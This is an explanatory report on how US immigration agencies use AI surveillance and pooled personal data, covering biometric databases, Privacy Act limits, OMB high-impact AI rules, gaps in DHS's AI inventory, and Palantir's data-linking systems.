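# AI surveillance and data sharing in immigration enforcement: how it works and who can hold it to account

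## The agencies, the databases and the rules on sharing personal data

AI surveillance in immigration enforcement is the use of automated tools and large collections of personal data to find, identify and track people a government may want to turn away, detain or deport. Some tools match faces or fingerprints. Others merge records from many sources to give officers a person's likely address. Nearly all depend on data that somebody else collected, often for reasons unrelated to immigration, such as paying for a hospital visit or assessing a tax bill. A separate body of law governs the sharing of such data, and in the United States it dates largely from the 1970s.

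A person who applies for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, gives a home address to a state office. The office passes enrollment data to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the program. From there the address can reach the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and its arrest and deportation agency, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications* (Gibbons-Shapiro, 2026), a University of Michigan policy brief, DHS has paid the software company Palantir more than $113 million to combine records from Medicaid, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and other sources into "dashboards" on individuals. ICE agents open the dashboards through apps such as Palantir's ELITE, which shows a person's address and criminal record with a score that estimates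 how recent and accurate the information is. An address on a tax return can take a similar route, though stricter law applies to it.

At the door, the officer may use a second app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph whoever answers. The app searches government databases for the face and returns the person's identity and citizenship or immigration status, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet*.

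This route begins at CMS and the IRS, which do not enforce immigration law. Three agencies inside DHS administer most of it. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) controls the border and ports of entry and also works inland. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for permanent residence, asylum and citizenship. ICE arrests, detains and deports people inside the country. Much of the data ICE uses comes from within DHS. USCIS holds the files of people who have applied for naturalization or refugee status, and CBP holds photographs of travelers. Outside DHS, the State Department decides whether to issue visas, and the Justice Department runs the immigration courts. The courts' database contains names, addresses and testimony, according to *Seeking to Ramp Up Deportations* (Migration Information Source, 2025). ICE also buys utility, credit and other records from data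 brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information.

### IDENT and HART

Mobile Fortify's fingerprint searches run against IDENT, the Automated Biometric Identification System, which is the central DHS database of fingerprints, faces and irises. The Office of Biometric Identity Management (OBIM) operates it. According to Biometric Update's *Inside the HART of the DHS Office of Biometric Identity Management*, IDENT was first used to study repeat crossers at the southwest border, and in 1999 it held 1.8 million identities. By 2018 it held over 220 million, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group (EPIC, 2018). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported more than 290 million as of April 2023 in *Biometric Identity System* (2023). Reason's *Facial Recognition* quotes a later description of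 more than 320 million identities and over 400,000 transactions a day.

IDENT holds about a billion face images, according to Biometric Update's *OBIM's futures identity team looks at needs for tomorrow and three decades ahead*. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) gives more than 1.2 billion for all the government databases that Mobile Fortify draws on. There are more images than people, probably because DHS files information by "encounter". A visa interview, an airport arrival and an arrest are three encounters and may produce three photographs of one person. According to a DHS notice on the system's administrative records, IDENT generates unique numbers to link individuals with their encounters, biometrics and other records. The linked records form a history of a person's dealings with the government. The database includes US citizens as well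 as foreigners.

GAO counted approximately 140 partners that would supply data to IDENT's successor or use its services, and most of them do both. They include DHS agencies, the Departments of State, Justice and Defense, state and local police, the intelligence community and foreign governments. A few only contribute data, such as historical information on gang affiliations. Biometric Update's *DHS's biometric power shift raises oversight concerns* puts the number at more than 40 federal and foreign stakeholders, but GAO counted subunits separately, including seven in the State Department. The partners use search results to issue visas, decide asylum eligibility, control access to sensitive sites and take law enforcement action.

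According to DHS, the privacy notice of the agency that collected the biometrics covers them, while OBIM's notice covers the linking numbers and other technical records. So anyone who wants to know what the government may do with a fingerprint in IDENT first has to find out which agency took it.

DHS has wanted to replace IDENT since 2011, when it reported problems with capacity, accuracy and security. It started the successor, Homeland Advanced Recognition Technology (HART), in 2016, with plans to add palm prints, voice and DNA in later phases. DHS is now building only the first phase, which covers fingerprints, faces and irises. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) gave a launch date of no later than September 2026, over seven years behind the original plan, and an expected cost of $2.9 billion including upkeep. *DHS biometric overhaul remains tied to Thales as HART deadline passes* (Kimery,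 2026) reported that DHS was still describing IDENT as its current system when that deadline passed.

In 2025 DHS put OBIM under its chief information officer, and the White House considered moving it into CBP. Supporters told Biometric Update that a closer tie to CBP would shorten the time between capturing a biometric and acting on it. Critics said OBIM, which serves dozens of partners, would become an arm of one enforcement agency. Congress's 2026 funding agreement gave OBIM $271 million and warned against any abrupt transfer of its functions, according to Biometric Update's *Congress deepens investment in DHS biometrics*.

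### Verifying a person and identifying one

A biometric system can make two kinds of comparison. In a one-to-one check, a person claims an identity and the software compares their face or fingerprint with the record for that identity, as when an airport gate compares a traveler with the photograph in their passport. In a one-to-many search, the software compares a face or fingerprint with a whole database and returns the closest candidates. The person doesn't have to claim an identity, so an officer can use this kind of search on a stranger.

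For both tasks, the software turns each image into a string of numbers and calculates how similar two strings are. If the score passes a threshold, the system reports a match. Searching a larger database produces more false matches, which name the wrong person. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. An impostor would have a one-in-a-million chance of passing a one-to-one check, but a search of 300 million records would produce about 300 false matches. Operators of large searches therefore set a stricter threshold, which makes the software more likely to miss the right person. If the right person isn't in the database, every candidate the search returns is wrong.

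At the border, DHS compares travelers with their travel documents (one-to-one matching) and searches watch lists and its whole fingerprint collection for aliases (one-to-many matching). Mobile Fortify also uses one-to-many matching, comparing each photograph with hundreds of millions of CBP or DHS records, according to Just Futures Law (2026), a legal advocacy group. Accounts differ on which face databases it searches. Reason describes emails that list CBP's photographs of people entering the country and a system on searches and seizures. Just Futures Law adds the Trusted Traveler programs, whose members gave CBP their photographs to get through airports faster.

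### The Privacy Act of 1974

The main statute on federal records is the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally bars an agency from disclosing a record about a person without that person's written consent. The exceptions are broad, and most cases depend on whether one applies.

The Act applies to a "system of records", a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or by an identifying number or symbol. The agency must publish a notice for each system in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, stating who the records cover, what they contain and who the agency may share them with. DHS (2024) revised the notice for ICE's arrest and removal records, whose stated purpose is to support the identification, apprehension and removal of people unlawfully in the country. The records also support arrests for offenses under other federal laws that DHS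 enforces, so they cover citizens too.

An agency can share a person's record internally without their consent if the recipient needs it for official duties. DHS relies on this rule to share records among its components. USCIS, for example, runs SAVE, a system that benefits offices use to check applicants' immigration status. According to DHS's SAVE notice, *Privacy Act of 1974*, other DHS components with a need to know may receive SAVE information for law enforcement or immigration purposes. DHS can therefore use information from a benefits check to inform an arrest without any agreement between two departments.

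The usual exception for sharing between departments is "routine use", which lets an agency disclose a record for a purpose compatible with the one for which it collected the record, if it has published the use in advance. The Act does not define "compatible". In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), a federal appeals court required a meaningful degree of convergence between the reason for collecting the information and the reason for disclosing it, and held that a general interest in law enforcement was not enough. But an agency can add routine uses without approval from Congress or a judge, by publishing them and allowing 30 days for comment. An earlier revision of the notice for ICE's arrest records, DHS's *Privacy Act of 1974* (2016), added 25 routine uses and modified 20 others. It also brought recordings of detainees' telephone calls into the system.

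A separate exception allows disclosure for a lawful civil or criminal enforcement activity. The head of the requesting agency must ask in writing and specify the part of the record wanted and the enforcement activity it is for. That wording suits a request about particular people better than a request for a whole database.

Law enforcement agencies can also exempt their systems from parts of the Act by issuing a rule. Depending on the system, the exemption can remove a person's right to see and correct a record, and the agency's duties to keep only relevant information and to collect it from the person concerned where practicable. In 2018 DHS created a system for biometrics from foreign and domestic outside bodies in the notice *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records*, and proposed exemptions for it in a companion rule, *Privacy Act of 1974*. The Identity Project, a civil liberties group,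 objected in *Comments on Privacy Act SORN and proposed exemptions* (2018) that DHS could collect such records directly from the people concerned but would not, and that the records would cover activity protected by the First Amendment, such as speech, religion and assembly. The first objection is much weaker legally if the exemption is valid. The second is harder to answer because an agency cannot exempt itself from the Act's limit on recording First Amendment activity, although that limit has an exception for authorized law enforcement work.

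Congress added rules on computer matching in 1988. Before two agencies compare certain sets of records by computer, they must sign a matching agreement that states the purpose, the legal authority and the expected results, and a board in each federal agency involved must approve it. An agency generally may not cut off a benefit based on a match until it has independently verified the information and given the person notice and a chance to contest it.

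These safeguards cover a narrow class of comparisons, chiefly those that check eligibility for federal benefit programs, recover money owed under them or compare federal personnel and payroll records. They exclude statistical matching, some tax matching, and matches that a criminal law enforcement agency runs to gather evidence against named people already under investigation. Comparing health insurance rolls with immigration files to find addresses for arrests also appears to fall outside the definition, because it does not test eligibility for a benefit. Under these rules, people have a right to notice before they lose food assistance because of a computer match, but not before ICE uses a match to locate them.

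The Privacy Act's largest gap is that only an "individual" can invoke it, defined as a US citizen or lawful permanent resident (green card holder). This excludes foreign students, temporary workers, most asylum seekers and people without legal status, who are the people immigration enforcement mostly concerns. The Judicial Redress Act gives limited rights to citizens of some allied countries. From 2007 DHS chose to apply Privacy Act protections to everyone in systems that held records on both citizens and foreigners, but this was a policy that a later administration could end. President Trump did so by executive order in 2017, and President Biden revoked that order in 2021.

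Even citizens have limited remedies under the Privacy Act. They can recover damages for intentional or willful violations that cause actual loss, and courts can order an agency to correct a record or grant access to it, but the Act has no general provision for an order to stop unlawful sharing. People who want such an order usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency action. That statute also protects people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents.

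### Privacy impact assessments and stricter statutes

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires an agency to conduct a privacy impact assessment before it develops or buys technology that handles personal data, or starts certain new electronic collections. The assessment sets out what information the system will collect, why, with whom the agency will share it and how it will protect it. The agency must publish the assessment where practicable. For example, when DHS began taking biometrics from foreign visitors under a program called US-VISIT, it published its assessment in January 2004 and attached it to a Federal Register notice.

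An agency can identify a serious risk in an assessment, describe a partial remedy and still go ahead with the system. An assessment is useful because it makes the risks public early, but only if the agency completes it before the system is in use. DHS handled this poorly with HART. It started the program in 2016, and in 2018 EPIC filed an urgent request for the assessment, which DHS appeared not to have completed. DHS released one in 2020, when, FedScoop reported, agencies still needed an authorization that depended on it before they could use HART's matching services. GAO later found that this assessment left out some categories of people whose data HART would store and some partners that would receive it. The timeline in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* cites a WIRED report that DHS approved Mobile Fortify after dismantling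 its centralized privacy reviews.

Much stricter statutes protect some kinds of data, most notably tax returns. In 1976, after the Nixon White House had tried to use tax files against political opponents, Congress made returns confidential unless the tax code itself permits a disclosure. The IRS therefore cannot share them with another agency just by publishing a new routine use. The protection covers every taxpayer, whatever their immigration status. It also has a practical purpose, because the tax system relies on people reporting their own income. Unauthorized immigrants paid nearly $100 billion in federal, state and local taxes in 2022, according to an Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy estimate cited by Migration Information Source, and some may stop filing if they expect the IRS to pass on their addresses.

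By contrast, a provision of immigration law dating from 1952 requires federal agencies to give immigration authorities, on request, information in their records about the identity and location of noncitizens. It does not mention tax or health records. Several disputes over data sharing depend on whether this general requirement overrides a more specific confidentiality rule.

### The two executive orders of 2025

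On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14161, which directs the State Department, DHS and other agencies to vet foreigners "to the maximum degree possible", whether they are seeking to enter the United States or are already there. Screening had traditionally centered on particular moments, such as a visa application or an arrival at an airport. The instruction to vet people already in the country gives agencies a reason to keep checking them and to look for more data to check against.

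Executive Order 14243 on "information silos", signed on March 20, 2025, requires agency heads to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified records and systems, in order to find waste, fraud and abuse. They must also authorize the sharing and consolidation of records across agencies, and rescind or modify internal guidance that hinders this. The order also seeks access to data from state programs that receive federal money, including data in third-party databases. It does not mention immigration enforcement, but Migration Information Source calls it a potent tool for DHS. By mid-2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk first led, was accessing databases at CMS, the IRS, the Social Security Administration, the food stamp program, the Postal Service, and the housing, education and veterans departments.

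Neither order can repeal a statute, and Order 14243 expressly limits itself to what the law allows. An agency that wants to share tax or health records still needs authority from Congress. The orders can change everything below that level, including internal policies, staff instructions and agencies' readiness to refuse one another's requests, which had provided much of the protection for personal data. According to *The Cybersecurity Risk at the Heart of Federal Immigration Enforcement*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, ICE has gone further and treated Order 14161 as a national security priority that overrides the duty to conduct privacy impact assessments. CSIS names no ICE memorandum that adopts this reading, so it remains an allegation. If ICE does take that view, its legal basis is weak because the duty comes from an act of Congress.

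### The case for sharing and the objection to repurposing

The government's first argument for sharing data is that it helps detect fraud. An agency that pays benefits cannot easily tell whether an applicant is eligible, or is using a dead person's Social Security number, without another agency's records. Sharing can also correct mistakes about identity, because fingerprints distinguish two people with the same name and birth date better than paperwork does. For ICE, the most direct benefit is help finding people. A person with a final removal order may have moved several times since the last court hearing, and a recent tax or insurance form may have the only current address. A newer address might also keep officers from raiding the wrong home.

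Past failures give some force to the argument for sharing data. In the 1990s the Border Patrol repeatedly caught Rafael Resendez-Ramirez, later known as the Railroad Killer, and let him return voluntarily to Mexico because agents did not know about his outstanding warrants. Migration Information Source recounts that after September 11, 2001, officials blamed poor sharing among intelligence, police and immigration agencies for the entry of some of the hijackers. Both cases support connecting security and criminal records with immigration records, but they give much less support for sharing Medicaid forms, which would not have revealed a warrant or a terrorist link.

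The opposing argument concerns repurposing, or using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, and it is older than any of these systems. In the 1960s federal officials proposed a national data center to pool records from many agencies, and Congress objected. In 1973 an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare proposed a code of fair information practices. It included the principle that people must be able to prevent information they gave for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. Congress passed the Privacy Act a year later, in the aftermath of Watergate. The Act's consent rule and its test of compatible purposes both come from the objection to repurposing.

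One objection to sharing personal data is that it is unfair to the people who provided it, often because the law or an urgent need left them little choice. Another is that it harms the program that collected the data if people stop applying or start giving false answers. Even with consent, data collected for one purpose may not be accurate enough for another. An insurance office needs an address where mail will arrive, so it does little harm if the patient now lives with a cousin across town, but the same error can send an arrest team to the wrong household. Combining records also adds a security risk because, as CSIS argues, a combined store is a more attractive target for foreign intelligence services than the same records scattered across agencies.

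The Privacy Act of 1974 treats federal agencies as separate record keepers, each with its own reasons for requesting data. Defenders of wider sharing can argue that the government as a whole already holds the information, and that a person under a lawful removal order has no right to stay hidden from it. But the separation between agencies matters most for people who are not targets, because a bulk transfer includes citizens and legal residents along with the people ICE wants to find. For example, *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* (Kimery, 2026) reports that ICE documents show mass analysis of voter data and plans to move an enriched version into ELITE. Only citizens may vote in federal elections, so nearly everyone in a voter file is someone ICE has no power to deport.

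## What official AI inventories and privacy assessments disclose

Since 2020, federal agencies have had to publish an AI use case inventory, which lists the ways they use AI. An executive order created this requirement, and Congress later wrote it into law. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, decides what each entry must contain. Together with privacy impact assessments, the inventories are the main official record of the software that immigration agencies run. Agencies write both documents about their own systems, so the documents are good evidence that a tool exists but weaker evidence that it works.

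The early inventories were incomplete and sometimes inaccurate. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that only five of the 20 agencies that reported AI uses gave full information on every use. GAO told DHS to fill in its missing fields, then found that gaps remained in the department's 2023 inventory. In February 2024, GAO also reported that DHS did not check whether the uses it listed were AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity entries GAO examined was not.

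### OMB's rules for high-impact AI

In 2024, OMB's memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* set minimum safeguards for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. From that December, agencies had to test such systems in real-world conditions and assess their impact before deploying them. On April 3, 2025, the Trump administration replaced the memo with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which kept most of the safeguards. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the new memo omits the explicit instruction to check whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups. Agencies must still describe any data on legally protected groups and plan against unlawful discrimination, but they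 could do both for a face-matching tool without measuring its error rate by race or sex.

Under the 2025 memo, a system is "high-impact" if an agency uses its output as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and if the effect on people's rights or safety is legal, material, binding or significant. Before using such a system, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment, and a colleague who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system for harm, train its operators and keep a human accountable for it. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision must be able to get a timely human review and appeal, and the public must be able to send feedback.

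OMB gave agencies 365 days to document these practices. Agencies had to stop using any system that did not meet them by April 3, 2026. The memo does not cover national security systems, and it exempts pilots of limited scale and duration that the agency's chief AI officer has certified. That officer can also waive a required practice for a particular system after a written risk assessment, if complying would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The memo states that it creates no rights for the public, so it does not help someone who wants to sue.

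The memo presumes that certain uses of AI are high-impact. In law enforcement, these include biometric identification, social media monitoring and risk assessments of individuals. They also include risk assessments of foreigners for immigration, asylum or detention purposes. The listed uses seem to include most of what ICE and CBP do with AI, but the presumption applies only to AI that serves as a principal basis for an agency's action, and the agency itself decides whether a tool does. An official who decides that it does not must tell the chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must normally publish a summary of its reasons.

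The memo was still in force in October 2026, when DHS updated its own AI directive. The updated directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, even for uses it prohibits, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. DHS can't cancel OMB's conditions by rewriting its own policy, so the change probably matters most for limits that DHS had set for itself. Searches for newer documents may also need to include the term "Super Intelligence", which an executive order of September 29, 2026 told agencies to use for AI. The order did not change the legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

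### The January 2026 inventory

DHS published its 2025 AI inventory on January 28, 2026. According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), the inventory listed 238 AI uses, 86 of them (36%) for law enforcement. DHS classed 35 of those 86 as high-impact. Across all categories, CBP had 83 entries and ICE had 51, nearly double ICE's total a year earlier.

FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) gives a second count, limited to active uses. DHS labeled 51 of them high-impact and 108 not high-impact. It classified the other 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", which exempts them from the minimum practices. DHS therefore exempted nearly half of the 97 uses it had either labeled or presumed high-impact. One of the exempted uses is ELITE, the Palantir app that shows agents where people live. DHS said it only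 produces standardized addresses.

ICE began using some of the tools that kept the high-impact label before it had finished the safeguards for them. In January 2026 it started scoring job applicants' resumes with OpenAI's GPT-4 while it was still carrying out the "pre-deployment" testing, the impact assessment and the independent review. It also had not finished the impact assessment for the face-matching app Mobile Fortify eight months after agents started using it. OMB's deadline for the safeguards was still two months away, so ICE did not yet have to stop using either tool.

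GAO reviewed the inventory in February 2026 and found that it contained the required information, EconoTimes reported. This was an improvement on 2023. But an agency can complete a field by reporting that it lacks a safeguard. In its January entry for Mobile Fortify, ICE reported no fail-safe to limit serious harm and no appeal process, according to FedScoop.

Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argued that DHS and ICE had fallen short of even the administration's minimal standards. According to EconoTimes, they object that the public can't assess a specific system's risks and effects from its inventory entry. The Mobile Fortify entry, which DHS updated in June, supports their objection. Asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, ICE answered, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established."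 It gave no monitoring results or performance rate, and said that it does not test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP operates. Without figures such as a false match rate or a count of mistaken detentions, an outsider can't judge the app from its entry.

### Disputes over the high-impact label

DHS usually justifies an exemption by saying that the AI supports a decision and a human makes it. The OMB memo partly allows for this, since AI can form part of a process in a high-impact category without being a principal basis for the outcome. But the memo also states that a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an officer's involvement doesn't settle whether the system is high-impact. DHS would have to show how much the officer relies on the output.

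Froude (2026), a research analyst at the legal organization Democracy Forward, argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that officers cannot review an AI output independently, because they cannot unsee it and often cannot check what the system left out. Froude gives the example of the defense company Anduril's border surveillance towers. The towers' software detects objects, decides whether each is likely to be a person, and alerts agents. DHS says the tool is not high-impact because it only alerts agents to items it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

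The general argument is too broad. Nobody can unsee the results of a document search either, and if influence alone were enough, almost every search tool in government would be high-impact. Froude also overstates the case in writing that DHS avoids the requirements altogether, since DHS did label 35 law enforcement tools high-impact. The tower example is much stronger because the decision to send agents seems to rest mainly on the software's alert. DHS could fairly say that any arrest rests on what the agents see, since they can check at the scene whether the software found a person or a cow.

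DHS posted a revised inventory in July, in a file dated June 12. The revision generally filled in the missing sections on safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Because it came three months after OMB's deadline, it is unclear whether the tools had met the requirements in April or whether DHS should have switched some of them off. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, raised that question with FedScoop.

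Several of the changes made the inventory less informative. CBP downgraded Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity to "determined not" high-impact without giving a reason, and erased the safeguard sections it had already completed. The lack of a reason seems inconsistent with OMB's rule on publishing justifications, unless CBP published one elsewhere. ICE moved a license plate reader, operational since September 2025, back to pilot status, which can exempt it from the safeguards, and deleted the safeguard fields. GAO's favorable finding in February was about the January version, before these deletions.

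Other revisions disclosed more. ICE revealed that a high-impact translation tool had been in use since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. The tool's new entry identified the vendor, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them. DHS also reclassified one tool, a screening system at the Transportation Security Administration, as high-impact and described its safeguards.

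### Why ICE ran 42 tools and listed 23

The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request government records and sue if an agency withholds them. The advocacy groups Just Futures Law, Pangea Legal Services and Mijente obtained internal records on immigration agencies' AI through such a lawsuit. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) reports that the records show ICE operated roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024. ICE's public inventory at the time listed 23.

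Some of the missing tools may have been legally exempt. The inventory covers only non-classified and non-sensitive uses, and only "to the extent practicable" (DHS, *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, 2025). DHS itself decides which uses are too sensitive to list. Other tools may be missing because they were adopted after that year's list was compiled. The department-wide inventory grew from 67 uses in 2023 to 158 active ones in the next edition, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, so the public list was far behind at the time of the May 2024 records.

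The internal and public lists may also have counted different things. GAO's cybersecurity example shows that officials may disagree about what counts as AI, and an internal list can include tools still in development or already retired. Such inactive tools seem to explain most of the difference at CBP, where the same records show about 75 systems, of which only 62 were active. CBP's public page now lists roughly 60 active uses.

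DHS may also have left tools out without a good reason, and its inspector general found evidence of this. According to EconoTimes, the auditors found that DHS had excluded 66 uses on its internal inventory from public reporting without formal justification. Nextgov reports that these included ICE's facial recognition system. The figure covers all of DHS, so nobody can match it to the 19 missing ICE tools. Still, the finding makes it unlikely that timing and definitions explain the whole gap. The problem extends beyond DHS. FedScoop's *AI use case inventory* reports that the FBI's top AI official said in 2026 that the bureau had 139 approved uses, more than double the number in its public inventory.

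The inspector general found these omissions in a broader audit of DHS's AI governance, dated January 30, 2025. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reports that the inspector general credited DHS with appointing a chief AI officer, issuing AI guidance and setting up working groups and a task force, but concluded that "more action is needed" to ensure responsible and secure use. The auditors made 20 recommendations, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's *DHS OIG Publishes Report on DHS’s Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They warned that without continuing governance, the department's AI was more likely to infringe people's safety and rights, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). Mackler says the main failing was that DHS had not done enough to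 show that its systems met the required practices, including by documenting how it tested them and evaluated their effects on privacy and civil rights. The audit predates OMB's 2025 memo, so it can't show how well DHS has applied the current rules.

Asking for records does not always produce the missing information. FedScoop asked ICE for details of a platform for building AI tools, which the inventory lists as the ICE Enterprise AI Assistant. ICE's September 2026 reply gave no accuracy or hallucination rates (how often the system makes things up) and did not name the AI companies involved. ICE said it was still choosing the models (Wilkinson, 2026, *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development*). That is a fair answer for an unfinished system, although ICE had expected to release a first version that summer.

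### Hurricane Score

ICE's Alternatives to Detention program supervises some people in the community while their immigration cases proceed. From February 2019, ICE used an algorithm called Hurricane Score to estimate how likely each person in the program was to abscond (leave secretly and evade the authorities). The algorithm used case information, demographic characteristics and how closely ICE was already monitoring the person to produce a score from one to five, with five the highest risk. Stricter monitoring made a high score more likely, and Mackler points out that a high score could then justify still stricter monitoring.

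An invented example shows how this feedback loop works. Suppose there are five levels of supervision, from an occasional check-in at level 1 to constant tracking at level 5. The algorithm adds up points as follows:

risk points = points for everything else + 10 × supervision level

A total of 41 to 60 points gives a score of three, 61 to 80 gives a four, and 81 or more gives a five. At each review, officers raise supervision by one level for anyone who scores four or five and keep everyone else at their current level.

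Two people with identical histories could each have 40 points before their supervision level is counted, with each level adding 10 more. One starts at level 1, and the other starts at level 3 because a different office was more cautious. The first has 50 points and a score of three, so that person stays at level 1. The second has 70 points and a score of four, and moves up to level 4. The total is then 80 and the score is still four, so the next review raises the person to level 5, where the total reaches 90 and the score becomes five. Neither person has done anything new, but the algorithm now rates one a moderate risk and the other the highest possible risk. With these numbers, anyone with 40 points who starts at level 3 or above will end up at level 5, and anyone who starts at level 2 or below will stay at the same level.

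Including supervision level in the formula may add information that the rest of the file lacks, since officers presumably assign stricter monitoring to people they have reason to worry about. But it also counts the officer's earlier judgment a second time, in a score that looks like an independent assessment. Scoring the same people without the supervision input would show whose ratings depend on it. An ordinary accuracy test could miss the problem, because closely monitored people are also more likely to be caught breaking a rule, which would seem to confirm their high scores. Mackler gives no figures on how often officers tightened supervision because of a score, so the size of the effect is unknown.

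The inventory revision posted in July 2026 lists Hurricane Score as retired. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies AI policy at the Brookings Institution, speculated to FedScoop that it had not helped ICE as the agency intended.

### Asylum Text Analytics

USCIS uses a tool called Asylum Text Analytics to flag asylum applications for extra scrutiny. It analyzes the lawyers and other preparers behind the applications as a network instead of treating each case separately. This can expose a preparer who sells the same invented story to many clients, but it could also cast suspicion on honest applicants who happened to use the same preparer.

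According to Mackler, records from the freedom-of-information lawsuit show that USCIS expanded the tool nationally before the department approved its privacy impact assessment. Any change the review recommended would therefore have come too late for people whose applications the tool had already flagged. Mackler proposes suspending any system that lacks a completed, public assessment, and argues that this would need no new law because the E-Government Act already requires the assessment first.

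Individual applicants would not have learned from even a timely assessment that the software had flagged them. USCIS training materials state that the agency does not inform them, and officers need special authorization before they raise the tool's findings in an interview. This restriction may stop officers from confronting people with weak evidence, but it may also keep applicants from giving an innocent explanation, such as that their translator used the same phrases for every client.

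## What contracts and testimony show about the systems that combine the data

DHS's AI inventory lists tools one at a time, but an officer who opens ELITE sees the combined output of many systems. Contracts, leaked ICE documents and sworn testimony are better evidence of how those systems connect. A contract is good evidence of what ICE bought, but it can't show how often officers use the product or whether it works. A draft or a request for information doesn't show that ICE bought anything. For ELITE, officers' testimony in an Oregon lawsuit provides some of that missing information.

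ICE's two main operational arms are Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), which investigates crime, and Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO), which arrests and deports people. In May 2024, HSI's intelligence office compiled a 12-page list of 115 systems and services that staff could ask to use, according to Biometric Update's *Leaked ICE inventory maps sprawling surveillance and analytics ecosystem*. The list covers ordinary databases as well as AI tools. One listed system held more than a billion airline travel records, covering 39 months of past and future trips.

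The list describes separate systems rather than a single master database. Investigators request access to them and carry results from one to another. A telephone number can lead to an address, the address to a vehicle, and the vehicle to the places where cameras recorded its license plate.

### How separate records become one profile

A combined profile begins with ingestion, when software copies records from each source and converts them to a common format. Some records have a labeled address field, but others are free text. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* (2025), the inventory entry for ELITE, describes using commercial large language models to extract addresses from warrants and rap sheets (criminal histories). A rap sheet may list addresses for a home, a workplace and the scene of an arrest, and a model can pick the wrong one. Copying can also make old information look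 new. If a broker resells an address from 2019 and ICE loads it in 2026, the software may treat the loading date as the date the person lived there.

The software must then match records that describe the same person, a task called record linking. This is easy when two records share a fingerprint or an alien registration number, which immigration authorities assign to a foreigner's file. Insurance, utility and vehicle records usually have neither, so the software compares names, birth dates and addresses. A common method adds points for each detail that matches, more for a rare surname than a common one, and subtracts points for each that conflicts. If the total passes a threshold, the software treats the records as belonging to the same person.

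A matching name and birth date can be weak evidence that two records belong to the same person. Suppose a large collection of records covers 40,000 women named Maria Garcia, born over a span of 50 years. That span contains about 18,000 dates, so on average about two of the women were born on each date. A false link could attach one woman's deportation order to another's address. As in a face search, a stricter threshold would reduce false links but miss more true ones, and a missed link can be just as harmful. If the software fails to connect a naturalization record with an older immigration file, a citizen still appears in the data as a foreigner.

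The software then scores each address, usually giving more weight to one that appears in several sources. But data brokers often buy from the same suppliers, so three matching addresses may all repeat the same mistake.

Finally, the software shows a simplified result to an officer or analyst, who may not see the doubts in the original records. For example, DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* (2025) describes a language model that writes a short summary of each web tip to ICE's tip line, which analysts read before the details. This saves time, but if the summary leaves out that the informant was only guessing, a weak tip will look strong.

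### Palantir's work for ICE

Palantir has supplied ICE's Investigative Case Management system (ICM) since winning the contract in 2014. Agents use it to search for people, vehicles, businesses, cases and arrests. Those with separate credentials can also access FBI and state police records through it.

In 2025 ICE hired Palantir to build ImmigrationOS, a platform that combines government and commercial data to help ICE decide whom to pursue. The contract is worth $30 million through 2027, according to *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026). *ICE advances sole source deal with Palantir for new surveillance backbone* (Biometric Update) reports that ICE ordered the platform as a prototype by modifying the existing ICM contract, and described it as an enhancement of ICM. The two systems share data pipelines and interfaces, so HSI's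 criminal investigators and ERO's deportation officers increasingly work from the same records.

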